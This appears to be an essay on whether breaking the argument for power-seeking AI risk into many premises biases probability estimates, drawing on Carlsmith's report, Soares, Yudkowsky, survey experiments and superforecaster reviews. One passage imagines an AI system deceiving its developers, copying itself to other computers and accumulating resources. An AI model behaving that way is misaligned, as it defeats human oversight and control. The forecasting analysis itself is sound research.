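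An example with invented numbers shows how large this error can be. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to a pessimistic view of AI, on which each of six premises has a 95% chance of being true, and 80% to an optimistic view, on which each has a 40% chance. Taken on its own, each premise has a probability of 51% (20% × 95% + 80% × 40%), and multiplying six of those gives 1.8%. But each premise is more likely on the pessimistic view, so each one that turns out to be true is evidence for that view and makes the remaining premises more likely. The correct conditional probabilities are 51%, 60%, 72%, 82%, 89% and 92%, and their product is 15%.

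Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, makes the same point about AI. If the first one or two stages that somebody named in advance have already happened, some underlying cause is probably at work, and it will make the later stages likely too. Carlsmith's credences don't rise in this way, since he gives premise 5 only 40%, the same as premise 3. He may have failed to update on the earlier premises, or he may not think his premises have much of a common cause. In his replies to Soares, he says that the difficulty of alignment seems to have little to do with how soon advanced AI arrives or how well society responds to it. The best candidates he could think of for a common cause were a very fast jump in AI capabilities, a generally incompetent civilisation, and the possibility that "Eliezer is right about stuff". But he said he was thinking of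 revising premise 5, because a world with a trillion dollars of AI damage might be more likely to end in disempowerment than he had assumed.

People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities. A forecaster who never goes above 90% can't give a six-premise argument more than 53% (0.9⁶), however good the argument is. With three premises the maximum is 73%, and with twenty it is 12%. Soares suspects a stronger effect, that people who want to look reasonably uncertain drift towards 50% at every step. The estimate for a chain of *n* steps then drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.5% for six. Soares points out that Carlsmith's 5% lies between those two numbers and worries that this estimate is mostly a product of the method.

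A ceiling of 90% would not explain Carlsmith's total, because it would affect only his 95% for premise 6. A general drift towards 50% might explain it. Six credences of about 61%, which is fairly close to 50%, would give the same total. But someone who was unsure about six different things could give the same numbers as Carlsmith without any such drift. Comparing versions with different numbers of premises doesn't settle the matter either. Carlsmith's three-premise version also comes to about 5%, but he tried to keep the versions consistent. Soares's own quick estimates came to 77% with three premises and 69% with six.

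A chain can also leave out routes to the same conclusion. Trump never had to pass Silver's last stage, because he won so many delegates that there was no convention fight. Carlsmith calls his total a lower bound because of omissions like this, but he told Soares that he doubts such routes account for anything close to half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If he is right, including them would less than double his total.

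Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add more stages, and that readers who know the dangers of overconfidence may be especially easy to persuade. In late March 2016, a 75% chance of Trump's nomination meant roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Those numbers might have sounded reckless without a prediction market to back them up. He thinks people should abandon the method, which he calls "a doomed methodology".

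### Kaufman's and Carlsmith's defences

Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman listed the things that would have to go right and multiplied their probabilities. Yudkowsky called the result an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy.

Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied to each charge. His probabilities were conditional, as a footnote in the original post said. He agreed that it is hard to imagine a world where several surprising things have already happened, but he had tried. For example, he thought simulating a person was unlikely to be too expensive, because a civilisation that could scan frozen brains would probably have very cheap computers. He had left out other routes to revival because he thought their chances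 were negligible. He put the chance of physically reviving the frozen body, instead of scanning the brain and running it as software, at under 0.1%.

Kaufman took the charge about middling probabilities more seriously, since an early version of his own list had this problem. It contained so many categories of "other" that miscellaneous failures alone had a 75% chance of ruining the plan, and he corrected this after a reader pointed it out. He concluded that people who use the method need to check for such inconsistencies, but he didn't think they should abandon it. He also denied being a motivated sceptic. He had wanted cryonics to work, and before doing the calculation he had set a threshold above which he would sign up.

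Kaufman pointed out that two examples picked by a critic can't show whether a method helps or hurts on average. His example of success was the conversion funnel, in which a business estimates what fraction of people get through each step towards a purchase. In his experience, multiplying these estimates works much better than guessing the overall rate. That is some evidence for splitting, but a business can usually measure how many people pass each step, and it soon finds out whether its estimate was right. Nobody has data on how often a trillion dollars of damage by AI systems leads to the disempowerment of humanity.

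Carlsmith lists most of these biases in his report and admits that they may affect his estimate. His main reply is that short arguments have their own bias, because they can hide how many things must go right for the conclusion to hold. Bias in one method also doesn't show that another is better, and some outcomes do require many things to happen.

Carlsmith gave Soares an extreme example, a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after winning the lottery. Anyone estimating the probability of this should obviously split it up. Other arguments only seem to have many parts. Carlsmith thinks the skill is to find the divisions an argument really has and, when several premises share a cause, to make that cause a premise. If Trump's talent as a campaigner would carry him through every stage, the forecaster should ask how likely he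 is to have that talent, and also allow for worlds where he wins without it. Carlsmith thinks the argument about AI needs at least three claims, roughly that advanced AI arrives by 2070, that alignment is a real problem, and that humanity fails to solve it and loses everything.

Soares agrees that some arguments have many necessary parts and others don't. He disagrees about which kind the argument for misaligned AI risk is, partly because he thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. So the dispute is only partly about psychology. Soares also proposes an ideal that Carlsmith could accept, in which the later conditional probabilities become so high that nobody could lower the total by splitting the claim further. This ideal is another form of the coherence requirement, and it leaves open how far real forecasters fall short.

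### Experiments on splitting an "or"

Most experiments on splitting use lists of alternatives, where any one item is enough to produce the outcome. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start, and asked what share of failures belonged to each branch. The full tree had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for all other problems. People who saw it put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Car mechanics were also insensitive to what was missing. When the researchers presented one branch as two smaller ones, people gave the two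 together a larger share than others had given the single branch.

Tversky and Koehler generalised this in 1994 as support theory. On their account, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and each description has a certain amount of support, meaning roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability that A rather than B is true is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

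where s stands for support. If A can happen in two ways, A₁ and A₂, then naming them brings to mind at least as much evidence as the general description does:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

In one study, Stanford students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. Those who judged "natural causes" as a single category gave an average of 58%. Those who judged its parts gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, which adds up to 73%. However, Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that naming unusual examples of a category can lower its judged probability, presumably because those examples are poor evidence for the whole category.

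Another cause of distortion is people's tendency to spread probability evenly over the listed possibilities, which Fox and Clemen call partition dependence in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). They think people start from an even spread and adjust too little for what they know. They found the effect in five studies, for both separate events and ranges of a continuous quantity. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

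For AI risk, this work suggests that listing more routes to a premise will usually make the premise seem more likely. Hadshar, for example, describes specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation as two routes to misalignment. Someone who considers each route separately will probably give misalignment a higher probability than someone who considers it only as a whole.

Partition dependence could also explain the drift that Soares describes. A premise has two listed possibilities, true and false, so a forecaster who spreads probability evenly between them gives each 50%. Knowledge of the subject should weaken the pull toward 50%, but no forecaster has experience of AI systems trying to take over the world.

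### Experiments on splitting an "and"

The classic finding is that people overestimate the probability that every item on a list is true, as every premise in an AI risk argument must be. Bar-Hillel (1973) let people bet either on drawing a red marble from a bag that was 50% red, or on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, with the marble returned after each draw. Most people chose the seven draws, though that bet had a 48% chance of winning (0.9⁷), compared with 50% for the single draw.

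This is almost exactly Yudkowsky's chain of 90% steps, but the error is in the opposite direction. Bar-Hillel's participants seem to have started from the 90% and reduced it too little. Their choices between bets show only which event they thought more likely, so the experiment doesn't measure how much they overestimated the probability of the seven draws.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found that people sometimes rate two events happening together as more likely than one of them alone, although a conjunction is never more likely than any of its parts (Fallacy Files, *The Conjunction Fallacy*). One of their experiments involved 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group gave an average of 0.47% for a Russian invasion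 of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations. The invasion gives a reason for the suspension, so the longer story sounds more plausible even though it requires more to happen.

A detailed story about an AI takeover could mislead people in the same way. Someone who hears how a system might deceive its developers, copy itself to other computers and build up resources may find the story more believable with each detail. Asking for the probability of each step and multiplying should help correct this, since Bar-Hillel's participants would have reached the right answer if they had multiplied.

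Whether multiplying corrects the error or overshoots depends on the probabilities of the steps. In Bar-Hillel's experiment people knew them. When people have to judge the steps as well, the results on fault trees become relevant, because every "and" is also an "or" seen from the other side:

not (A and B and C) = (not A) or (not B) or (not C)

A list of six things that must happen is therefore a list of six ways for the story to fail. Support theory predicts that people will judge failure more likely when those six ways are named separately than when they are grouped as "something will prevent this." Kaufman's 75% for "other reasons" looks like an example, since each of his categories was another way for cryonics to fail. Splitting a claim into steps can correct the estimates of people who found it too likely because it made a good story, but it can also mislead people who hadn't made that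 mistake.

Critics of long chains tend to overlook that a pull towards 50% also affects estimates made without splitting the claim. Suppose a forecaster shifts every probability they state a quarter of the way from their real belief to 50%, so that a belief of 90% comes out as 80%. The table shows the overall probability the forecaster would reach with one, three or six equally likely premises.

| Real belief about the whole | One direct estimate | Three premises | Six premises |
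|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 52% | 39% | 26% |
| 5% | 16% | 6% | 4% |

The forecaster in the top row would do best to answer directly, and using six premises would halve their total, which is the error Soares has in mind. Splitting helps the forecaster in the bottom row, because their direct estimate is more than three times too high, while their six-premise total is only slightly too low. Real forecasters surely don't follow such a tidy rule (people are willing to give 1% to things they think very unlikely), but the example shows that the same bias can favour either method. It would help us choose between the methods if we knew whether the person really thinks the risk is high or low, but that is what we wanted the estimate to measure.

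### Does splitting make estimates more accurate?

Researchers can test whether splitting a question makes people's estimates more accurate when the true answer is known. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon did this in 1975 with 151 participants and questions such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans had used in 1970. Half estimated the answer directly. The others estimated several components, from which the researchers calculated the answer. Splitting improved accuracy, especially on questions people knew little about.

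In experiments with 280 people and ten problems, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) found that splitting a problem into parts improved estimates when the answer was a very large number and people were highly uncertain about it, but often made estimates worse on other problems. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) asked people for whole probability distributions for unknown quantities and found no clear benefit from splitting.

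It isn't clear what this implies about AI risk. People are very uncertain about that risk, which counts in favour of splitting. But the participants were mostly estimating quantities, and a guess about packs of film can be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction. Multiplication helps with such questions partly because errors in different components can cancel. If three of six components are 10% too high and three are 10% too low, the product is only 3% too low. If all six are 10% too low, it is 47% too low. The multiple-stage fallacy is supposed to be an error of the second sort, with too low a probability given to every premise. The success of splitting with other questions is therefore only weak reassurance, especially since nobody can check an estimate for AI catastrophe against a known answer.

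### Different wordings in a survey of AI researchers

Nobody appears to have randomly assigned AI researchers to breakdowns with different numbers of premises. The closest published experiment is in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and used the survey partly to test how much wording matters. They invited everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 15% took part. Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

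| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, at any time | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The version about control describes a narrower event than the one above it. Extinction from failing to control advanced AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, but AI could also cause extinction in other ways, such as by helping someone design a weapon. The narrower event should therefore be less likely, but its median estimate is twice as high. The difference between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2022 survey had the same medians in much smaller groups. The pattern looks like a milder version of the Poland result, in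 which naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

The effect is smaller than the medians suggest, because people favour round numbers and a modest shift in opinion can move a median from 5% straight to 10%. Across the three versions, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% ranged only from 41% to 51%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey (Grace, 2025) stresses this stability and concludes that the median researcher sees at least a 5% risk whichever version they answer. Wording affected the answers, but not enough to turn a small risk into a large one. None of the versions asked for the probabilities of successive premises, so the experiment tests the effect of how the target event is described more than the effect of how finely the argument is divided.

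Comparisons without random assignment are much harder to interpret. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of the question in the table's first row. Before the event, their median was around 50%, ten times the AI researchers' median. The adapted version added a remark about "unimpeded" development and had people choose a range instead of typing a number. The audience had also chosen to attend, and they answered more than two years after the researchers, following a lot of AI progress. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

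Grace and colleagues found a far larger difference in forecasts of when AI will be able to do all human work. One group predicted when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Another predicted when they could do the same for every *occupation*. Both groups were asked to consider what is feasible, regardless of whether anyone would adopt the machines.

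| What machines can do | Respondents | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 774 | 2037 | 2116 |

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The task milestone should come no earlier than the other, but respondents expected it 69 years sooner. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had gaps of more than 60 years too. A gap of this size would matter to a breakdown like Carlsmith's, whose deadline is 2070. By that year the forecast for tasks is above 50% and the forecast for occupations is below it. (Carlsmith's premise 1 requires less than either milestone, so neither forecast can stand in for his 65%.)

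Before predicting when full automation would be possible, the people asked about occupations predicted when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Full automation requires every occupation to be automatable, so answering these questions first resembles splitting an "and" into its parts. The people who did so gave much later dates for full automation, as critics of long chains would expect. The questions may also have corrected an oversight, if the people asked about "every task" forgot how many tasks are hard to automate. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap. Only the task version told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and some respondents may have thought of physical work only when they considered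 occupations.

In the 2025 journal version of the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report a third way of estimating the date. Researchers estimated how far their own area of AI had moved toward human-level performance since they began working in it. At that rate, the median time remaining was 19 years, close to the 24 years in the forecast for tasks and far from the 93 years for occupations. This is some evidence that the occupation version produced the odd result, though progress may not continue at the same rate, and an area of AI covers much less than all human work.

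The form of the answer also affected the estimates. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they expected a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of a milestone, and half gave the probability of reaching it by certain years. For the milestone about tasks, respondents who gave years put the 50% chance 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 described the results as "coming soon". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey of AI researchers, in which more than half favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. That survey result is about policy, so it can't be compared with the medians for extinction.

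The largest effect of wording comes from a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues discuss as a warning about their own numbers. One group of college graduates saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts doubts that the AI researchers behind the 5% figure really believe the risk is that small, because it knows of only one case of the effect, and because researchers who have thought a lot about the impact of very advanced AI give similar or slightly higher numbers than the rest. Even if the effect is real, it is unclear which format gives more accurate estimates. The number of premises could hardly have as large an effect. A forecaster who was certain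 of all six of Carlsmith's premises but wrote 50% for each would get a total only 64 times too low.

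## Do the same forecasters reach the same total by a different route?

A few people have assigned probabilities to Carlsmith's premises and also estimated the same risk in some other way. These cases are the closest the literature comes to comparing one forecaster's totals under two breakdowns. In many of them there is only one estimate, because the forecaster multiplied the premise probabilities and gave the product as the total. In the rest, the direct estimate is usually higher than the product. The gaps range from a factor of 1.5 to about 700, but the largest may come from misread questions, and the smaller ones also have possible explanations besides the long chain of premises.

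### Carlsmith's other versions

In an appendix to his report, Carlsmith restates his argument with three premises, again with a deadline of 2070:

1. People will be able to build APS systems at an affordable cost (65%).
2. It will be much harder to build practically PS-aligned APS systems than practically PS-misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy (35%).
3. Deployed, practically PS-misaligned systems will disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe (20%).

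These multiply to 4.6%, compared with 5.1% for the six premises. Carlsmith rounds both to 5%.

If anything, the three-premise total should be higher, because it covers every future in which all six premises are true, plus futures in which people deploy dangerous systems without having had strong incentives to build them. The two sets of credences are therefore incoherent, though only by about half a percentage point.

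It is possible to find where the half point went. Carlsmith lowered the alignment premise from 40% to 35% on purpose. He thinks that without strong incentives to build APS systems, a misaligned one is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy. His 80% for strong incentives then fixes the probability *x* that he must give the alignment premise when incentives are weak:

35% = (80% × 40%) + (20% × *x*)

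This gives *x* = 15%, which fits his explanation. The 20% for the last premise is harder to defend. In the longer version, premises 4 to 6 multiply to 24.7%. Of the 35 percentage points on the alignment premise, 32 come from futures with strong incentives, where that 24.7% applies. Even if catastrophe never happened in the futures that make up the other three points, the last premise should be at least 22.6% (24.7% × 32/35). If catastrophe were just as likely in those futures, it should be 24.7%. An answer of 25% would have been closer and made the total 5.7%.

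The discrepancy is probably just rounding, since all of Carlsmith's credences are multiples of 5%. Changing the credence in the last premise by five percentage points changes the three-premise total by more than one percentage point, which is twice the discrepancy.

The close match is weak evidence of whether splitting the argument biased Carlsmith, because he was aiming for consistency. He found the cross-checking somewhat helpful, but doubted that the shorter version protected him much against framing effects, since he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. A version with many more premises would have been a more demanding test, because critics of long chains would expect its total to be lower. Carlsmith thought such an expansion might be useful for revealing hidden conditions, but he didn't attempt one.

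He also wrote two positive versions, which list ways for things to go well. In the shorter one, APS systems don't become feasible (35%), or they do but alignment isn't much harder (65%), or it is but deployed systems don't cause a catastrophe (80%). Any one of these is enough, so their contributions add up:

35% + (65% × 65%) + (65% × 35% × 80%) = 95.5%

That leaves 4.5% for catastrophe, the same as before apart from rounding. The positive version with six claims leaves 5.1%. The totals had to agree, because every number in the positive versions is exactly 100% minus the matching number in the negative ones. They would have been a real check only if Carlsmith had estimated the positive claims separately.

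His later increase to above 10% isn't a comparison of breakdowns either. The note announcing it gives a new total but no new numbers for the premises, and he may have changed his mind about AI in the year between the two estimates.

### Garfinkel and Kokotajlo

Open Philanthropy asked a dozen outside reviewers for their own probabilities for Carlsmith's premises. One reviewer, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, answered 30%, 80%, 15%, 50%, 30% and 75% on Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. For his overall probability, he wrote that his answers implied 0.4%. That question came just after Carlsmith's own six numbers and their product, so multiplying was the obvious thing to do.

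After the reviews came out, Garfinkel said he had been a little surprised by how small his 0.4% estimate was. At the time, he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. He was open to the idea that having so many required steps had biased his estimate downwards, even if the argument really does need them all. Carlsmith said he was open to it too.

If "a couple of percent" means 2%, the gap is a factor of five. One possible cause is that Garfinkel found premises 4 and 5 hard to evaluate separately. When he tried to picture an AI system causing a trillion dollars of damage, he didn't know whether to imagine ruined infrastructure, a financial crash, a pandemic from a lab leak or a policy that slowed economic growth. Some of these would be much more worrying signs of a coming takeover than others. He said he would rather skip premise 4 and estimate the probability of disempowerment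 directly.

But that boundary can't explain the whole gap. Garfinkel's answers to premises 4 and 5 imply a 15% probability of disempowerment if the first three premises are true. For his total to reach 2% with his other answers unchanged, that probability would have to be 74%. Carlsmith's equivalent figure is 26%, and Garfinkel describes himself as somewhat more optimistic than Carlsmith. So either several of Garfinkel's answers were too low, or his expectation of a couple of percent was too high. The second possibility is serious because people may also avoid extreme numbers when they estimate a risk directly, and 2% is a natural answer for a risk that seems remote.

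Garfinkel also volunteered his expectation after seeing the product. Another reader, who merged the last three premises, got about 50% but had expected roughly 65% to 85%. People whose product matched their expectations had less reason to mention it, so remarks like these tend to exaggerate how often splitting lowers an estimate.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who researches AI forecasting, gave the premises 77%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 98%. These multiply to 44%, but his stated total was 65%. He explained that his real view was more pessimistic than the product for reasons related to the multiple-stage fallacy. Because he corrected for the fallacy deliberately, the gap shows how large he thought the correction should be and isn't independent evidence that the fallacy affected him.

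To reach 65%, Kokotajlo would have to raise at least one of his first three probabilities. Those multiply to 52%, so even certainty about the last three premises wouldn't be enough. His answers for the last three were already between 90% and 98%, and the gap can't be closed just by correcting them for the error that critics of long chains often describe, which is failing to update on earlier premises when judging later ones. If he kept his 77% for the feasibility of APS systems, the other five premises would have to average about 97%, and the 75% for alignment difficulty would have to rise the most.

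His gap may have another cause. Kokotajlo also argued that one should defer at least a little to people who are more pessimistic. A forecaster who adjusts the total for this but not the premises will get two different numbers, even if splitting the argument had no effect on them.

Soares's quick estimates came to 69% with six premises and 77% with three, and he thought even 77% was a bit too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he attributes this partly to the multiple-stage fallacy and partly to catastrophes that don't quite satisfy all three premises. Including those catastrophes would broaden the event being estimated, so it wouldn't correct a bias in the original estimate.

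Nine of the twelve reviewers, including Garfinkel and Kokotajlo, gave a number for every premise. Kokotajlo's is the only one of the nine totals that differs from the product of the premise estimates by more than rounding. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2022), the forecaster Eli Lifland gave the product of his estimates, 30%, as his answer. He predicted about 35–40% for any existential catastrophe in which AI plays a part, which is again a broader event.

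Kokotajlo's product is about 107 times Garfinkel's, while his direct estimate of 65% is about 32 times Garfinkel's 2%. If the direct estimates are closer to their real beliefs than the products are, the long chain would have made their disagreement look about three times larger than it was, but most of the disagreement would remain.

### The superforecasters' medians

Open Philanthropy also paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 for a review of Carlsmith's report by superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Twenty-one of them, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, gave their probabilities in September 2022, working alone. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the superforecasters and some others could challenge one another and revise their answers. The final figures, from May 2023, are the medians of everyone's last forecasts.

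| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, September 2022 | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact power-seeking | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
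| Product of the six figures | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Stated total | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

By May 2023 the superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith had, and the last three much lower ones. In his 2023 summary of the project, Carlsmith says he has become somewhat more sceptical of his own view but hasn't moved far towards theirs. He is especially reluctant to defer to them on premise 6, which he sees as largely a question of ethics.

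He also points out that the six final medians multiply to about 0.2%, while the median total is 1%. If one person had given these answers, they would be incoherent, and the total for catastrophe would even exceed the 0.5% implied for disempowerment. This looks like a clear case of a long chain of premises lowering the estimate.

In September, however, the product of the medians was 0.9%, about three times the median total. Between the two rounds, the product fell by about three quarters while the median total more than tripled. A bias that always pushes products downwards wouldn't produce this reversal.

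A product of medians needn't equal the median of the products, even if every forecaster is perfectly coherent. Suppose three people estimate two premises:

| | Premise 1 | Premise 2, given premise 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Ben | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Cy | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 9% |

The medians of the two premises multiply to 4%, less than half the median total of 9%. If Cy had answered 50% to both, both medians would have been 50% and their product 25%, but the median total would still have been 9%. Multiplying the medians can therefore give a number that is far too low or far too high, depending on Cy's answers, even though nobody has made a mistake.

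Something like the second case happened in September. One AI expert was certain of premises 2 and 3 but gave premise 4 a probability of 0.001%. Another gave 2% to premise 4 and 50% to premise 5. A single tiny answer makes a forecaster's total tiny, but it changes the median for that premise no more than a merely low answer would. Several superforecasters gave at least one premise a very low probability, so their totals were mostly lower than the premise medians would suggest.

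Comparing each forecaster's six-premise product with their own stated total avoids this problem. Eighteen of the 21 superforecasters gave a single number for the total. The median of their products was about 0.2%, and the median of their stated totals was 0.25%. The typical superforecaster was therefore close to coherent, although the panel's medians appeared to be off by a factor of three.

The published individual answers come from the first round, so outsiders can't repeat this check for May 2023. Combining medians may explain the entire fivefold gap in the final figures. Rounding may have contributed too. All the final medians are whole percentages, and if forecasters could enter only whole numbers, someone whose premises multiplied to 0.2% would have had to choose between 0% and 1%.

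### Where individual totals and products differ

In September, 13 of the 21 superforecasters gave a total that matched the product of their premises, allowing for rounding. Like most of the reviewers' totals, these carry no independent information about how likely the forecasters would have thought the catastrophe if asked directly. Four others gave a clearly different total:

| Superforecaster | Answers for premises 1 to 6 | Product | Stated total |
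|---|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 67.5%, 72%, 70%, 7%, 5%, 6% | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 90%, 80%, 95%, 40%, 15%, 10% | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 60%, 95%, 50%, 50%, 20%, 98% | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 85%, 95%, 100%, 100%, 20%, 99% | 16% | 12% |

Expert 4's total is about 700 times the product, and expert 9's is 37 times. These gaps are far larger than any the reviewers reported, and a misreading of the questions could explain them.

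Expert 4's last three answers are 7%, 5% and 6%, and the stated total is 5%. These numbers make sense together if expert 4 ignored the instruction to assume the earlier premises. They would then mean a 7% chance of a trillion-dollar failure by 2070, a 5% chance of disempowerment and roughly the same chance of catastrophe. Expert 9's answers of 40%, 15% and 10%, with a total of 15%, look similar. Reading the answers as unconditional fits much better than reading them as conditional, but the fit isn't perfect. Expert 4's numbers would make disempowerment less likely than a catastrophe that consists of it, which is impossible.

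This kind of misreading makes the product far too low, because doubts about early premises are counted again at every later step. If expert 4 meant 7% for a trillion-dollar failure and 5% for disempowerment as unconditional probabilities, the chance of disempowerment given such a failure would be 5/7, or 71%, but multiplying treats it as 5%. For expert 9 it would be 38% instead of 15%, very close to Carlsmith's 40%. In both cases the stated total would better reflect what the forecaster believed.

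Two other superforecasters seem to have been unsure what to assume. Non-expert 10 gave 20% for premise 6 and a total of "20% or around 0%". The 20% in the total could be a repeat of the answer to premise 6, which assumes that disempowerment has already happened, and "around 0%" could be the probability without that assumption. Non-expert 8 answered premise 6 with either less than 0.5% or 5%. The original data had 0.01% for several of this person's answers, and Carlsmith replaced them after reading the written review.

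AI expert 10 answered each question twice, once under each of two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged the answers. The averaged premise probabilities multiply to 0.005%, while the averaged stated total is 0.1%. This gap doesn't show that the expert was incoherent, because the average of several products can differ from the product of the averages, and the same is true of medians. For example, if someone gives two premises 90% each under one definition and 10% each under the other, the products are 81% and 1%, which average 41%, but the averaged answers are 50% each and multiply to only 25%.

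That leaves non-experts 1 and 6, whose totals differ from the product by more believable amounts. Non-expert 1's total of 5% is nearly twice the product, as critics of long chains would predict, though 5% is also a round number and was Carlsmith's own total. Non-expert 6's total is a quarter lower than the product. Two cases in opposite directions can't establish a general bias, but they give some idea of how much a forecaster's total may change when they do more than multiply.

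### The questions about AGI

In the second part of the project, the superforecasters also answered questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their median probabilities that AGI will exist were 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming AGI exists by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that loss of control over it would cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200.

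Multiplying 40% by 6% gives 2.4%. This looks like a total from a breakdown with only two premises, and it is more than twice the panel's 1% and over ten times the 0.2% from the six medians. It would be a mistake to credit the shorter chain with the difference, because the questions also differ in other ways:

- The catastrophe can happen at any time up to 2200, which allows 130 more years than Carlsmith's deadline.
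- Any loss of control over AGI counts if it leads to the outcome. There is no requirement that incentives were strong, that alignment was much harder, or that AI systems did a trillion dollars of damage first.
- The condition is that AGI exists by 2070, whereas Carlsmith's first premise is only that APS systems become possible and financially feasible.
- The 2.4% is itself a product of two medians, so it may not match what a typical member of the panel thought.

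A coherent forecaster could hold both views. Someone might give a 1% chance to catastrophe by 2070 and another 1.4% to a later one in worlds where AGI arrived before 2070. To compare the effect of the breakdowns, the panel would have needed to estimate the probability of the same catastrophe by the same date under each one.

The gap between 80% for APS systems and 40% for AGI is more puzzling. Carlsmith notes that the two figures are technically compatible because the definitions differ, but he isn't sure the definitions justify such a large gap. If any AGI would also count as an APS system, then the medians, read as one person's views, imply a 40% chance that by 2070 people could build APS systems but AGI doesn't exist. Some of those worlds are easy to imagine. People might be able to build the systems but choose not to, or the systems might be superb at hacking but unable to do most jobs.

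Still, 40 percentage points seems like a large gap. It resembles the gap between AI researchers' forecasts for automating every task and their forecasts for automating every occupation. The superforecasters were asked the APS question as the first step of someone else's argument for catastrophe, and the AGI question on its own. That may have affected their answers, though Good Judgment didn't test this by varying how the questions were presented.

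Evidence from another group fits better with the AGI figure. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters and experts on particular risks forecast possible catastrophes and debated them. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the superforecasters' median forecasts of hardware costs, spending and algorithmic progress can be put into a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, keeping her assumptions about how much computation is needed. The model then gives a median date of about 2090 for transformative AI, which Cotra defines as AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. With her own inputs in 2020, the median was 2050. The Good Judgment panel's answers imply a median date for AGI between 2070 and 2100, which is consistent with 2090. This is only weak support, because transformative AI isn't the same as AGI and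 the date depends heavily on Cotra's model.

If the superforecasters had given APS systems the same 40% as AGI, the product of their six medians would have halved, from 0.2% to 0.1%. That is a large relative change, but their low answers for premises 4 and 5 reduced the product much more.

### Asking forecasters about the bias

At the end of Good Judgment's survey, after a short description of the multiple-stage fallacy, the superforecasters were asked whether the product of their probabilities differed significantly from the probability they would have given if they had estimated the same catastrophe directly, and in which direction. The earlier reviewers hadn't been asked this question.

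The question has a major advantage over the AGI questions because the target event stays the same. But it requires people to imagine an estimate they never made, after they have already worked through the premises. Its wording also reveals the expected direction of the bias. Some people will look for a discrepancy because the question suggests one, and others will defend the number they have just calculated.

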